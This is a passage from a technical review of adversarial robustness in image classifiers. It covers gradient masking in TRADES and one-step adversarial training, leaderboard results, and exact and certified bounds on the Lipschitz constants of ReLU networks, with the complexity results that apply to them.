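The gradient penalty and CURE produced most of the robustness of AT without training on the loss at any attacked image. Smoothing is therefore a cause of robustness in these networks. Correlations alone could not show this, because smoothness might only have accompanied robustness that came from training on attacked images. Both methods still fell short of AT, so AT may not work only by smoothing.

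The penalties are less good at showing which kind of smoothness matters, because flatness and linearity are hard to change separately. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits. Even if the logits changed along a perfectly straight line, the loss would bend, and it would bend more the faster they changed. Qin and colleagues turned this into a bound:

|δ·∇Loss(x)| ≤ √( 2(γ + e) / p_y ),

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. If p_y = 0.8, γ = 0.01 and e is negligible, the first-order change in the loss is at most 0.16. Penalising non-linearity therefore flattens the loss as well. When Qin and colleagues removed the gradient term from LLR, accuracy under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 fell only from 51.13% to 49.38%. On ImageNet the term mattered more, and accuracy fell from 47.00% to 41.30%.

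Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried a penalty that encourages the gradient of a class score to line up with the edges in the image, without limiting the gradient's size. The resulting Swin Transformer kept 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 60% of the figure for adversarial training. They take this as evidence that image-like gradients directly cause robustness. But the method also made the gradients visibly smoother, so the experiment does not separate the effect of edge alignment from that of smoothness.

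The results for LLR conflict. Qin and colleagues found it more robust than AT under the strongest attack, while Yang and colleagues found it about half as accurate as AT under PGD. The LLR network that Yang and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 91.44%, nearly five points above the best LLR network in Qin and colleagues' table, which suggests that Yang and colleagues used a weaker penalty or a weaker search. Knowing which penalty was used therefore reveals little about how smooth or robust a network will be unless its strength, its search and the activation function are also known.

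## Networks that only look smooth to gradients

Most measurements of smoothness in AT and TRADES networks come from searches that follow gradients. If a search finds only small changes in the output, the network may change slowly throughout the perturbation ball, or the gradients may have led the search away from steeper regions, which is called gradient masking.

### A steep drop that the search misses

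Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input, and the perturbation t can be anything from −0.03 to 0.03. The margin is 2 + 5t up to t = 0.02, where it reaches 2.1, and then falls by 400 per unit of t, ending at −1.9 when t = 0.03.

The margin reaches zero near t = 0.025, so the classifier is not robust. PGD starting from t = 0 misses the drop because the margin decreases slightly to the left, so the attack moves left and stops at t = −0.03, where the margin is still 1.85. A search for the largest ratio of output change to distance, like the one Yang and colleagues used, also misses it. The ratio is 5 everywhere on the gentle stretch, so its gradient is zero and the search stays where it began. It returns a constant of 5, while the true local constant is 400. With a margin of 2 and L = 5, the margin certificate would wrongly certify the entire ball as safe.

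Random restarts solve the problem in one dimension, because one start in six lands on the steep part. They help much less with images. If the drop occurs only where ten particular pixel values have all risen by more than 0.02, a random start lands there about once in 60 million tries.

Very large logits also mask gradients, by making the cross-entropy loss almost flat. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network that kept 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD much more effective. A Lipschitz search for the largest change in the logits would not have this weakness, because it bypasses the softmax, so it can succeed on a network where an attack fails.

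Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some used operations with no useful derivative, some transformed the input at random, and others ran computations so deep that the gradients vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. When a defence cleaned up the image with a non-differentiable step, for example, they ran that step as usual but computed the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged.

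They also listed five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks that use no gradients work better than attacks that do.
- Some images survive even when the attack may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation radius does not make the attack more successful.

Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case of masking, so a defence that shows none of the signs may still be masking its gradients.

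### TRADES runs that fool PGD

Training with TRADES can mask a network's gradients by chance, although the method was not designed to do so. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times with β = 3 and ε = 8/255, changing only the random seed. The table gives accuracies in per cent for two of these runs.

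| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 23.93 | 21.28 | 21.67 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 19.24 | 18.85 | 19.20 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

Anyone who compared these networks on clean images and under PGD would choose the unstable one, although it is only half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is the weakest attack in AutoAttack against the regular network and by far the strongest against the unstable one. Researchers, including Li and colleagues, commonly keep the version of a network with the best PGD accuracy during training, which favours versions with masked gradients.

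Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. They varied β, the batch size (the number of images per weight update) and the learning rate (which scales each update), and trained ten networks at each setting. The table shows how many of the ten networks at each setting were unstable on CIFAR-100.

| β | Batch 128, rate 0.01 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 |
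|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The number of classes seems to matter too. With batches of 256 on CIFAR-10, one of six runs was unstable at β = 1, and none was at β = 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, two of three runs were unstable at β = 1, all three at β = 3 and none at β = 6. On CIFAR-100, all three runs at β = 1 were unstable even with the usual lowering of the learning rate during training. Their accuracy averaged 28.80% under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

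### Detecting and repairing the instability

PGD accuracy barely moves when a run becomes unstable, so Li and colleagues tracked a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If an attack on x ends at x′, then

FOSC = ε ‖∇Loss(x′)‖₁ − (x′ − x)·∇Loss(x′).

FOSC is how much more loss the attack could gain by moving elsewhere in the ball, if the loss were a straight line with the slope it has at x′. It is zero when the gradient offers no further improvement, and high when the attack has stopped at a point where, by this estimate, the loss could still rise a lot. Li and colleagues also measured how well the signs of the gradients agreed from one attack step to the next. In an unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102 (the 102nd pass through the training images), and the agreement between steps changed sharply at the same time. Plots of the loss around the images were jagged.

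FOSC detects this jagged kind of masking but not every kind. In the one-dimensional example, PGD ends at t = −0.03 with a FOSC of exactly zero, because the gradient there points out of the ball. A low FOSC therefore does not show that the attack found the worst point. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, covers more cases by combining a FOSC threshold with a comparison of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

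The instability seems to come from the attack that TRADES uses during training, which maximises the KL divergence without using the label. In the unstable run, the network sometimes classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones. The gradient of the KL penalty with respect to the weights spiked in some batches, while the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed fairly steady. When Li and colleagues replaced the training attack with standard PGD, which uses the label, and kept the KL penalty, the instability almost disappeared. Average AutoAttack accuracy was 19.98%, about the same as in regular TRADES runs, but clean accuracy fell from 53.42% to 50.26%. This experiment is better evidence about the cause than the spikes are, because it changes only the attack.

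Some unstable runs recovered without help, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. In one of them, clean training accuracy dipped at epoch 142 and FOSC fell almost to zero in the same epoch. They suggest that a difficult batch caused an unusually large weight update, which moved the network out of the jagged region.

Their remedy imitates this event. If FOSC exceeds a threshold at the end of an epoch, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next one. They also do not keep any version of the network whose FOSC is above the threshold. With the seeds that had produced unstable runs, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, and the gap between PGD and AutoAttack shrank from 14.7 to 4.5 points, compared with 4.3 in regular runs. With adversarial weight perturbation, an existing technique for smoothing the loss with respect to the weights, all ten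 runs at β = 3 were unstable, compared with seven without it.

### Consequences for measured Lipschitz constants

The training attack in TRADES searches for a large change in the network's outputs, much as a Lipschitz search does. This attack failed in the unstable runs, so a Lipschitz search with about ten gradient steps could easily fail too and return a constant that is far too low. Li and colleagues did not measure Lipschitz constants, so the size of the error is unknown. At β = 1 or 3, a low constant from such a search is hard to trust unless a gradient-free attack has also failed to do better than PGD.

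Masking lowers the measured constant and is most common at low β, so it does not explain why Yang and colleagues measured lower constants as β rose. If it affected their networks at β = 1 or 3, the true constants there are higher than reported and fall more steeply towards β = 6.

These results also don't show that the low constant at β = 6 is an artefact. At that setting, only one CIFAR-100 run in ten was unstable with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, and none was unstable with larger batches. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody should fully trust TRADES as a baseline for problems with many classes without their remedy. That is too sweeping for β = 6, the value used for the original CIFAR-10 network. But ten stable runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about a quarter, and the eight-point rule would not catch milder masking. Comparing PGD with Square Attack takes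 little enough compute to do for every network.

### The collapse of one-step adversarial training

AT with PGD is slow because every weight update needs several attack steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that training with FGSM could work nearly as well as with PGD, or fail completely. They tested networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

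| Training attack | Clean, % | Under PGD, % | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image itself | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.37 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.33 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.17 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.06 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. It is sudden, unlike the gradual loss of accuracy in robust overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a collapse around epoch 23 of a ResNet-18 run. Accuracy under PGD, a stronger attack than the FGSM used in training, fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

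Local linearity explains this. If the loss is linear throughout the ball, its gradient is the same everywhere and one FGSM step finds the exact worst point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the loss is to linear by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point in the ball. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch of the collapse. Before then, the average loss that PGD found was never more than 5% higher than the loss that FGSM found.

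Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help because they make the training attacks more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to a corner of the ball, where each pixel value changes by exactly ε. Accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so diversity was not essential. A random start also makes the average perturbation shorter, and a straight line fits the loss better over a shorter distance. With early stopping in both cases, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Random starts only postpone the problem, because networks trained with them still collapsed at a radius of 10/255.

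Even a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters can collapse. One filter in such a network turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, and setting it to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so they added a penalty on poor alignment, called GradAlign. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255 but made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM.

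*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the collapse as a network learning to mask its gradients from FGSM. The masking is weaker than in the unstable TRADES runs, since PGD attacks still succeed. A multi-step Lipschitz search can also work, as it did on the collapsed network that Li and Yu measured. The problem is not fully solved, and *SORA* (2026) still uses plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging how well newer methods avoid the collapse.

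Multi-step training is not immune. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw collapses with two-step PGD, though only at larger radii than with FGSM.

### Certified-training losses as a remedy

One-step training fails because the network can reduce the loss that the attack finds without reducing the worst-case loss. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) added an upper bound on the worst-case loss to the training objective. They used interval bound propagation (IBP), which starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output. The final ranges give the upper bound. IBP does not search for an attack, so misleading gradients cannot make this bound too low.

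Two of their losses combine the loss under attack with the IBP loss. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two, and Exp-IBP takes a weighted average of their logarithms. A third method, ForwAbs, needs less computation. It adds a penalty on a rough estimate of the width of the final ranges, which takes one extra pass through the network. All three methods prevented FGSM training from collapsing on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 24/255.

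De Palma and colleagues also trained a seven-layer network for 160 epochs. The base for ForwAbs was N-FGSM, a one-step attack with strong added noise. The table gives the average percentage accuracy under AutoAttack over five runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 | 7.13 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92 | 17.61 | 14.39 | 4.31 |
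| IBP alone | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 | 3.78 |
| AT, 5 steps | 37.32 | 18.19 | 11.47 | 5.52 |
| AT, 10 steps | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 | 6.15 |

At the two larger radii on CIFAR-10, IBP alone beat ten-step AT without using any attack. At 24/255, the interval bounds also proved robustness for 16.56% of the test images, nearly all of those that survived AutoAttack. At the usual radius of 8/255, IBP was almost 11 points worse than ten-step AT. It was also worse on CIFAR-100.

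Tuning these losses for robustness also greatly reduced clean accuracy. On SVHN, adding MTL-IBP to N-FGSM caused a collapse at 12/255 that did not occur with N-FGSM alone. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the loss's extreme sensitivity in deep networks, where the intervals widen with every layer.

### Multi-step training under stronger attacks

AT with enough PGD steps has held up much better. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined the version by Mądry and colleagues and found no sign of masked gradients. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack stayed at 47%. Athalye and colleagues noted that Mądry and colleagues had already checked for all five warning signs.

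Croce and Hein later lowered the measured robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 47.04% to 44.04%. The original TRADES network lost about as much. Other defences in the same test fell much further, one from 66.9% to 26.93% and another from 31.4% to zero.

The results of the separate attacks are also evidence against gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 53.10% accuracy under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, but only about 44% to 45% under each of the three attacks that do. The TRADES network had a similar gap of four to six points. Gradients therefore help an attacker against both networks, whereas they hindered the attacker in the unstable TRADES run.

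Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is a less clear case. It kept 88.56% accuracy under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and 90.57% under both versions of Auto-PGD, which does. It is a warning sign that the attack without gradients was slightly stronger, although the gap is only about two percentage points.

### The best results on CIFAR-10

*RobustBench* is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and accepts outside submissions of attacks tailored to particular networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 98 of its CIFAR-10 entries for attacks at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The best had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The entries date from 2018 to 2024, so the record had stood for about two years by July 2026. The best ordinary classifier in the comparison had 99.5% clean accuracy.

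The record network is AT-style, with a later modification. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the original with the TRADES loss at β = 5 on 300 million synthetic images, and it reached about 74%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists this original version as first on the leaderboard. It was trained with batches of 2,048 images, far larger than those in the unstable runs. Bartoldson and colleagues also report that accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack is usually only about one point higher than under AutoAttack, which is reassuring.

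Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised the figure from 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining. Before each activation function, they inserted an operation that replaces any value close to its training-set average with that average. The operation's gradient is zero for those values, so the team could not easily train the network with it in place.

A zero gradient is also a common cause of gradient masking. AutoAttack relies on Square Attack to detect this, but Square Attack is several points weaker than the other attacks on ordinary AT and TRADES networks, so it could miss a false gain of 1.6 points. A better test would be an attack that computes gradients as if the operation were absent, as Athalye and colleagues did with other defences. Until that test confirms the gain, 73.71% is the safer figure for the best robust accuracy.

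More computing power alone is unlikely to raise accuracy on attacked images much. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the accuracy of networks of many sizes and predict that it will level off near 90%. In a small study, they found that people classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some perturbations had changed what the image appeared to show. They estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations with current methods, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

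## Exact values and proven bounds for the Lipschitz constant

A proof that a network is smooth has to start from the weights, which determine the gradient at every point in the perturbation ball. An attack cannot provide such a proof. For a network with a few dozen neurons, a solver can compute the local Lipschitz constant exactly in about a minute. For larger networks, the practical option is an upper bound, which can be many times too high.

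### Why upper bounds are loose

The oldest bound, which Szegedy's group used, multiplies the norms of the weight matrices. The product is a valid bound for a ReLU network because ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it is exact only if every layer stretches the same change by as much as it can.

A network with a single input shows how wrong this can be:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 1) + 0.5.

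The network f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 1) + 0.5 always outputs 0.5 because the two ReLU terms cancel, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Multiplying the ∞-norms of its two weight matrices gives an upper bound of 2. The ∞-norm is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one neuron. It is 1 for the first layer and 2 for the second, whose weights are 1 and −1. The bound is loose because taking absolute values removes the minus sign that makes the terms cancel.

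A better method checks which ReLUs are on. If x stays between −0.1 and 0.1, both ReLUs have positive inputs and a slope of 1, so the method correctly gives f a slope of 1 − 1 = 0. If the interval includes x = −1, each ReLU could be on or off. A method that treats the two separately must allow for one being on while the other is off, so its bound is 1.

Such errors multiply with depth. If each of 18 layers doubled the bound, the result would be 262,144 times too high.

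### An exact method for small networks

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, by Jordan and Dimakis, presents LipMIP, which they describe as the first method to compute the constant exactly for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations.

Jordan and Dimakis use the generalised Jacobian to handle the kinks in a ReLU network. This is the ordinary Jacobian at a smooth point, and at a kink it is the set of Jacobians that occur arbitrarily close by and all their weighted averages. For a single ReLU at zero, it contains every slope from 0 to 1. They prove that the local constant equals the largest norm of any generalised Jacobian in the region, for any number of outputs and any choice of norms.

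At a kink, standard software can return a slope outside this set. For example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is always 1. The machine-learning library PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. The error arises because both ReLUs have their kink at the same point. Jordan and Dimakis call a network "in general position" if its kinks intersect only as randomly placed ones would. They prove that the chain rule gives exactly the generalised Jacobian for such networks, and that almost every choice of weights produces one.

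The cancelling network is one of the rare exceptions, since both its kinks are at −1. LipMIP lets a ReLU whose input is exactly zero be either on or off, so on an interval containing −1 it would return 1, which is a valid upper bound but not the exact value. Changing one bias from 1 to 1.001 separates the kinks and creates a short stretch where only one ReLU is on and the slope is 1 or −1, so 1 becomes the exact value.

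LipMIP formulates the search for the steepest gradient as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has a variable a, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. The constraints link a to the sign of the ReLU's input, so the solver considers only on/off combinations that occur at some point in the region.

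The program must also contain the backward pass that computes the gradient. There, each ReLU multiplies the signal y that reaches it by a, and a product of two variables is not linear. If y is known to lie between l and u, though, four linear inequalities can replace the product z = a·y:

l·a ≤ z ≤ u·a and y − u(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ y − l(1 − a).

The second pair forces z to equal y when a = 1, and the first pair forces z to be 0 when a = 0. LipMIP computes the limits l and u by propagating ranges through the network before the solver starts. The solver then maximises the norm of the gradient, using the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ perturbations.

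In the worst case the running time grows exponentially, but stopping the solver early still gives an upper bound. Letting each a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into a linear program, called LipLP, which is much faster to solve and also gives an upper bound.

### How far off the faster methods are

Jordan and Dimakis used exact Lipschitz constants to measure the errors of other methods. Their MNIST network distinguished 1s from 7s and had three hidden layers of 20 neurons each. They computed its Lipschitz constant over an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1. They also tested networks trained on synthetic data, with ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, over the whole unit cube.

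In the table, a negative error means the method's value was below the true constant. The radius column shows how each MNIST error would change the radius of a margin certificate, where 1 is the radius from the exact constant.

| Method | Type of result | MNIST, error | MNIST, radius | MNIST, seconds | Synthetic, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | lower bound | −42% | 1.72 | 0.33 | −33% |
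| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | 1.59 | 20.57 | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact | 0% | 1.00 | 69.19 | 0% |
| LipLP | upper bound | +39% | 0.72 | 0.23 | +362% |
| FastLip | upper bound | +63% | 0.61 | 0.002 | +388% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | 0.47 | 20.57 | +39% |
| SeqLip | estimate | +120% | 0.46 | 0.02 | +99% |
| Product of norms | upper bound | +213% | 0.32 | under 0.001 | +997% |

Random sampling, which reports the largest gradient at randomly chosen points, underestimated the constant by more than 40% on a network with only 60 hidden neurons. CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled gradients, was too low on one problem and too high on the other, so no fixed correction would make it reliable.

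The ranking of the proved bounds depends on the region. FastLip first determines which ReLUs must be on or off throughout the region, then lets the rest have any slope from 0 to 1. This gives a fairly tight bound in a small ball, where few ReLUs can switch. Many more can switch on the whole cube, where the bound was nearly five times the true constant.

LipSDP gave the tightest proved bound on the cube but a looser one than FastLip and LipLP on the small ball. It bounds the ℓ2 constant over all possible inputs, so restricting the region does not tighten it. Converting an ℓ2 constant to an ℓ∞ constant can also multiply the bound by up to the square root of the input dimension, which is 28 for MNIST and about 3 for the synthetic problem.

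The errors in the estimates also grew during training, at least on a synthetic dataset, so the methods are least accurate on finished networks, which are the ones people want to compare. Yang and colleagues searched by following gradients, which should miss less than random sampling does. Even an error of 42% would be far too small to explain the 33-fold difference they found between ordinary training and TRADES on CIFAR-10. But nobody can compute the exact constant for networks of that size, so the error there is unknown.

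### Adversarial training and the exact constant

Jordan and Dimakis also trained one architecture on a synthetic dataset with several kinds of regularisation and used LipMIP to track the exact Lipschitz constant. The constant rose during training with every method, but stayed lowest with one-step adversarial training (FGSM). ℓ2 weight decay produced a higher constant than no regularisation, even though it penalises large weights.

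Gradient masking can't explain this result, because LipMIP doesn't follow gradients to search for a steep point. The result shows that AT can lower the true local constant, not only the value that a search finds. However, the setting was tiny, and the AT used was FGSM training, which can collapse on CIFAR-10. The comparison also uses only the constant, so smaller logits could account for part of the reduction.

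Jordan and Dimakis did not expect LipMIP to work on large image classifiers. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 applies more than half a million ReLUs to each image, compared with 60 in their MNIST network. Even on the MNIST network, the standard deviation of the running time was as large as its mean.

### Why approximation is hard too

Jordan and Dimakis proved that, under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm can guarantee a value within a modest factor of the true Lipschitz constant for every ReLU network, even though such an approximation would be good enough for many purposes. Their proof turns a graph, a set of vertices with edges joining some of them, into a network whose Lipschitz constant is the size of the graph's largest independent set. An independent set is a group of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and finding the largest one is a classic hard problem.

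The network has one input for each vertex. Its first hidden layer limits each input to the range from −1 to 1, and c_i denotes the result for vertex i. The second hidden layer has one ReLU for each vertex, with the input

c_i − Σ c_j − (n_i + 1 − κ), summed over the neighbours j of vertex i,

where n_i is the number of neighbours and κ is a small positive number. The terms c_i and −c_j can each be at most 1, and there are n_i + 1 of them. The ReLU is therefore on only if c_i is almost 1 and c_j is almost −1 for every neighbour. Two neighbouring vertices can never satisfy this together, so the vertices whose ReLUs are on always form an independent set.

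The output is the sum of these ReLUs, each divided by n_i + 1. Each active ReLU adds at most 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and exactly 1 where none of the relevant inputs has been limited. These contributions never cancel, because an input cannot raise one active ReLU and lower another. The largest gradient norm therefore equals the size of the largest independent set. A small change to the network gives the same result for ℓ1 perturbations.

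The proof is for the whole input space, but the steepest points it uses all lie in the cube where every input is between −1 and 1. The local Lipschitz constant on that cube is therefore just as hard to approximate as the global one.

### The refuted assumption

Theorem 4 of the paper proves that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of a network with d inputs to within a factor of d^(1−η), for any η above zero. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. ETH is widely believed but unproven.

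The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. It stated that, for some fixed c > 0, every 3-SAT algorithm takes at least 2^(cn) time on formulas with n variables. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that beats this limit, with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes ETH with a computer-checked proof.

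Jordan and Dimakis's theorem still holds, because no step in their construction uses ETH. For the hardness of independent set, their appendix relies on Zuckerman's *Linear Degree Extractors and the Inapproximability of Max Clique and Chromatic Number* (2007), which proves that approximating the largest clique in an n-vertex graph to within a factor of n^(1−η) is NP-hard. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. Swapping the joined and unjoined pairs in a graph turns cliques into independent sets, so the same result holds for independent sets.

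The theorem therefore assumes only that P and NP differ, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Whether they differ was still an open question in November 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), though most researchers expect that they do.

The theorem's definition of d needs correcting. The main text defines d as the size of the network's full description, but the construction supports the stated factor only when d is the number of inputs. The full description also has to list the graph's edges, whose number can grow with the square of the number of vertices, so the factor is closer to the square root of the description's size.

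*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves several related results, some of which depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). A ReLU network divides its input space into regions where it is linear, and a simple algorithm finds the Lipschitz constant by checking every region. The paper showed that this algorithm is essentially the best possible if ETH holds. The table shows which results still rest on a valid assumption.

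| Result | Assumption it needs | Still supported? |
|---|---|---|
| No fast exact algorithm, one hidden layer | P ≠ NP | yes |
| No fast approximation within any constant factor, two hidden layers | P ≠ NP | yes |
| No fast approximation within d^(1−η), two hidden layers, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | P ≠ NP (published under ETH) | yes |
| The number of inputs affects the running time by more than a separate factor | FPT ≠ W[1] | yes |
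| Checking every linear region is essentially optimal | ETH | no |

The fourth row concerns algorithms whose running time is some function of the number of inputs times a fixed power of the network's size. Such an algorithm could be fast for large networks with few inputs. Froese and colleagues rule it out assuming that two classes of problems, FPT and W[1], are different. The failure of ETH would not imply that they are the same.

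The claim in the last row is no longer supported, but it could still be true. Fortnow makes this point about ETH's consequences in general, and adds that the new algorithm doesn't speed up all NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. The algorithm also has no practical use for 3-SAT itself. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best proved running time tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such a formula, so the refutation does not make Lipschitz constants any easier to compute.

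These theorems concern worst-case networks, and a network that encodes a graph is very different from one trained on photographs. LipMIP's solver needed only about a minute for an MNIST network with 2^60 conceivable on–off patterns. Some special types of network are also provably easier. Froese and colleagues show that the ℓ1 constant is quick to compute for input-convex networks, whose outputs are convex functions of their inputs. A convex function is steepest in any given direction far out along it, so it is enough to check two directions for each input coordinate. For the ℓ∞ constant, the same reasoning requires checking every combination of signs, or 2^d directions for d coordinates. Networks trained by AT or TRADES are not normally convex.

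### Bounds from semidefinite programming

LipSDP avoids checking on–off patterns by using a property that ReLU has everywhere. When the input of a ReLU changes by Δv, its output changes by some amount Δz between 0 and Δv. In either direction, then,

Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

In the cancelling network, both ReLUs receive the same change Δx, and the output changes by Δz₁ − Δz₂. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

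Δx² − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)² = (Δz₁ + Δz₂ − Δx)² + 2Δz₁(Δx − Δz₁) + 2Δz₂(Δx − Δz₂).

The first term on the right is a square, and the ReLU property makes the other two nonnegative. The left-hand side is therefore at least zero, so the output never changes by more than the input does. This proves, without using the locations of the kinks, that the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which is half the product of the norms.

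LipSDP finds proofs of this kind automatically. It gives each neuron a non-negative weight, which is 2 for both neurons here, and searches for the weights that give the smallest provable constant. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix built from the variables must have no negative eigenvalues. The matrix covers every layer at once, so the computation becomes impractical for deep networks.

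*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* replaces the large program with a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so computation time grows in proportion to the depth. A faster variant replaces the small programs with formulas. Both versions still give a proved upper bound on the ℓ2 constant.

The method also uses its bounds on the early layers to limit the inputs that each later neuron can receive within the region. A ReLU whose input stays positive throughout the region has slope 1, and one whose input stays negative has slope 0. For the cancelling network with x between −0.1 and 0.1, both output changes then equal Δx, and the bound falls from 1 to the correct value of 0.

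As the region shrinks around a point, the bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian there, which is the best possible result. This is also the easiest case, because no ReLU switches in a small enough ball, so the network is linear and one gradient calculation would give the constant. But an ℓ2 ball that contains every allowed perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 needs a radius of 1.74. The method also assumes a plain feedforward network, whereas most AT and TRADES networks have ResNet skip connections, which add a layer's input to a later layer's output.

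Other methods improve on FastLip for ℓ∞ perturbations. One, by Shi and colleagues, bounds the Jacobian and then splits the problem into cases by fixing a chosen ReLU as on or off. Each case has fewer undecided ReLUs and so a tighter bound. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, describe the method's bounds as nearly as tight as those of mixed-integer programming, on somewhat larger networks.

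### Changing the network to tighten the bound

Undecided ReLUs are the main source of looseness, so Han and Kim remove some of them. They start with an adversarially trained network, replace selected ReLUs with straight lines, and learn the lines' slopes and intercepts through further adversarial training. A straight line has one known slope, so it adds no uncertainty to the bound. Earlier work on this technique, linearity grafting, chose ReLUs that were often undecided but made little difference to the output, while Han and Kim choose the ones that loosen the bound most.

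To choose which ReLUs to replace, they multiply the range of each ReLU's possible inputs by the size of the weight connecting that ReLU to a neuron in the next layer. A ReLU's score is the largest such product over a set of images and a selected group of next-layer neurons. In every layer but the last, they consider the 80% of neurons that are most often undecided and replace the 15% that score highest.

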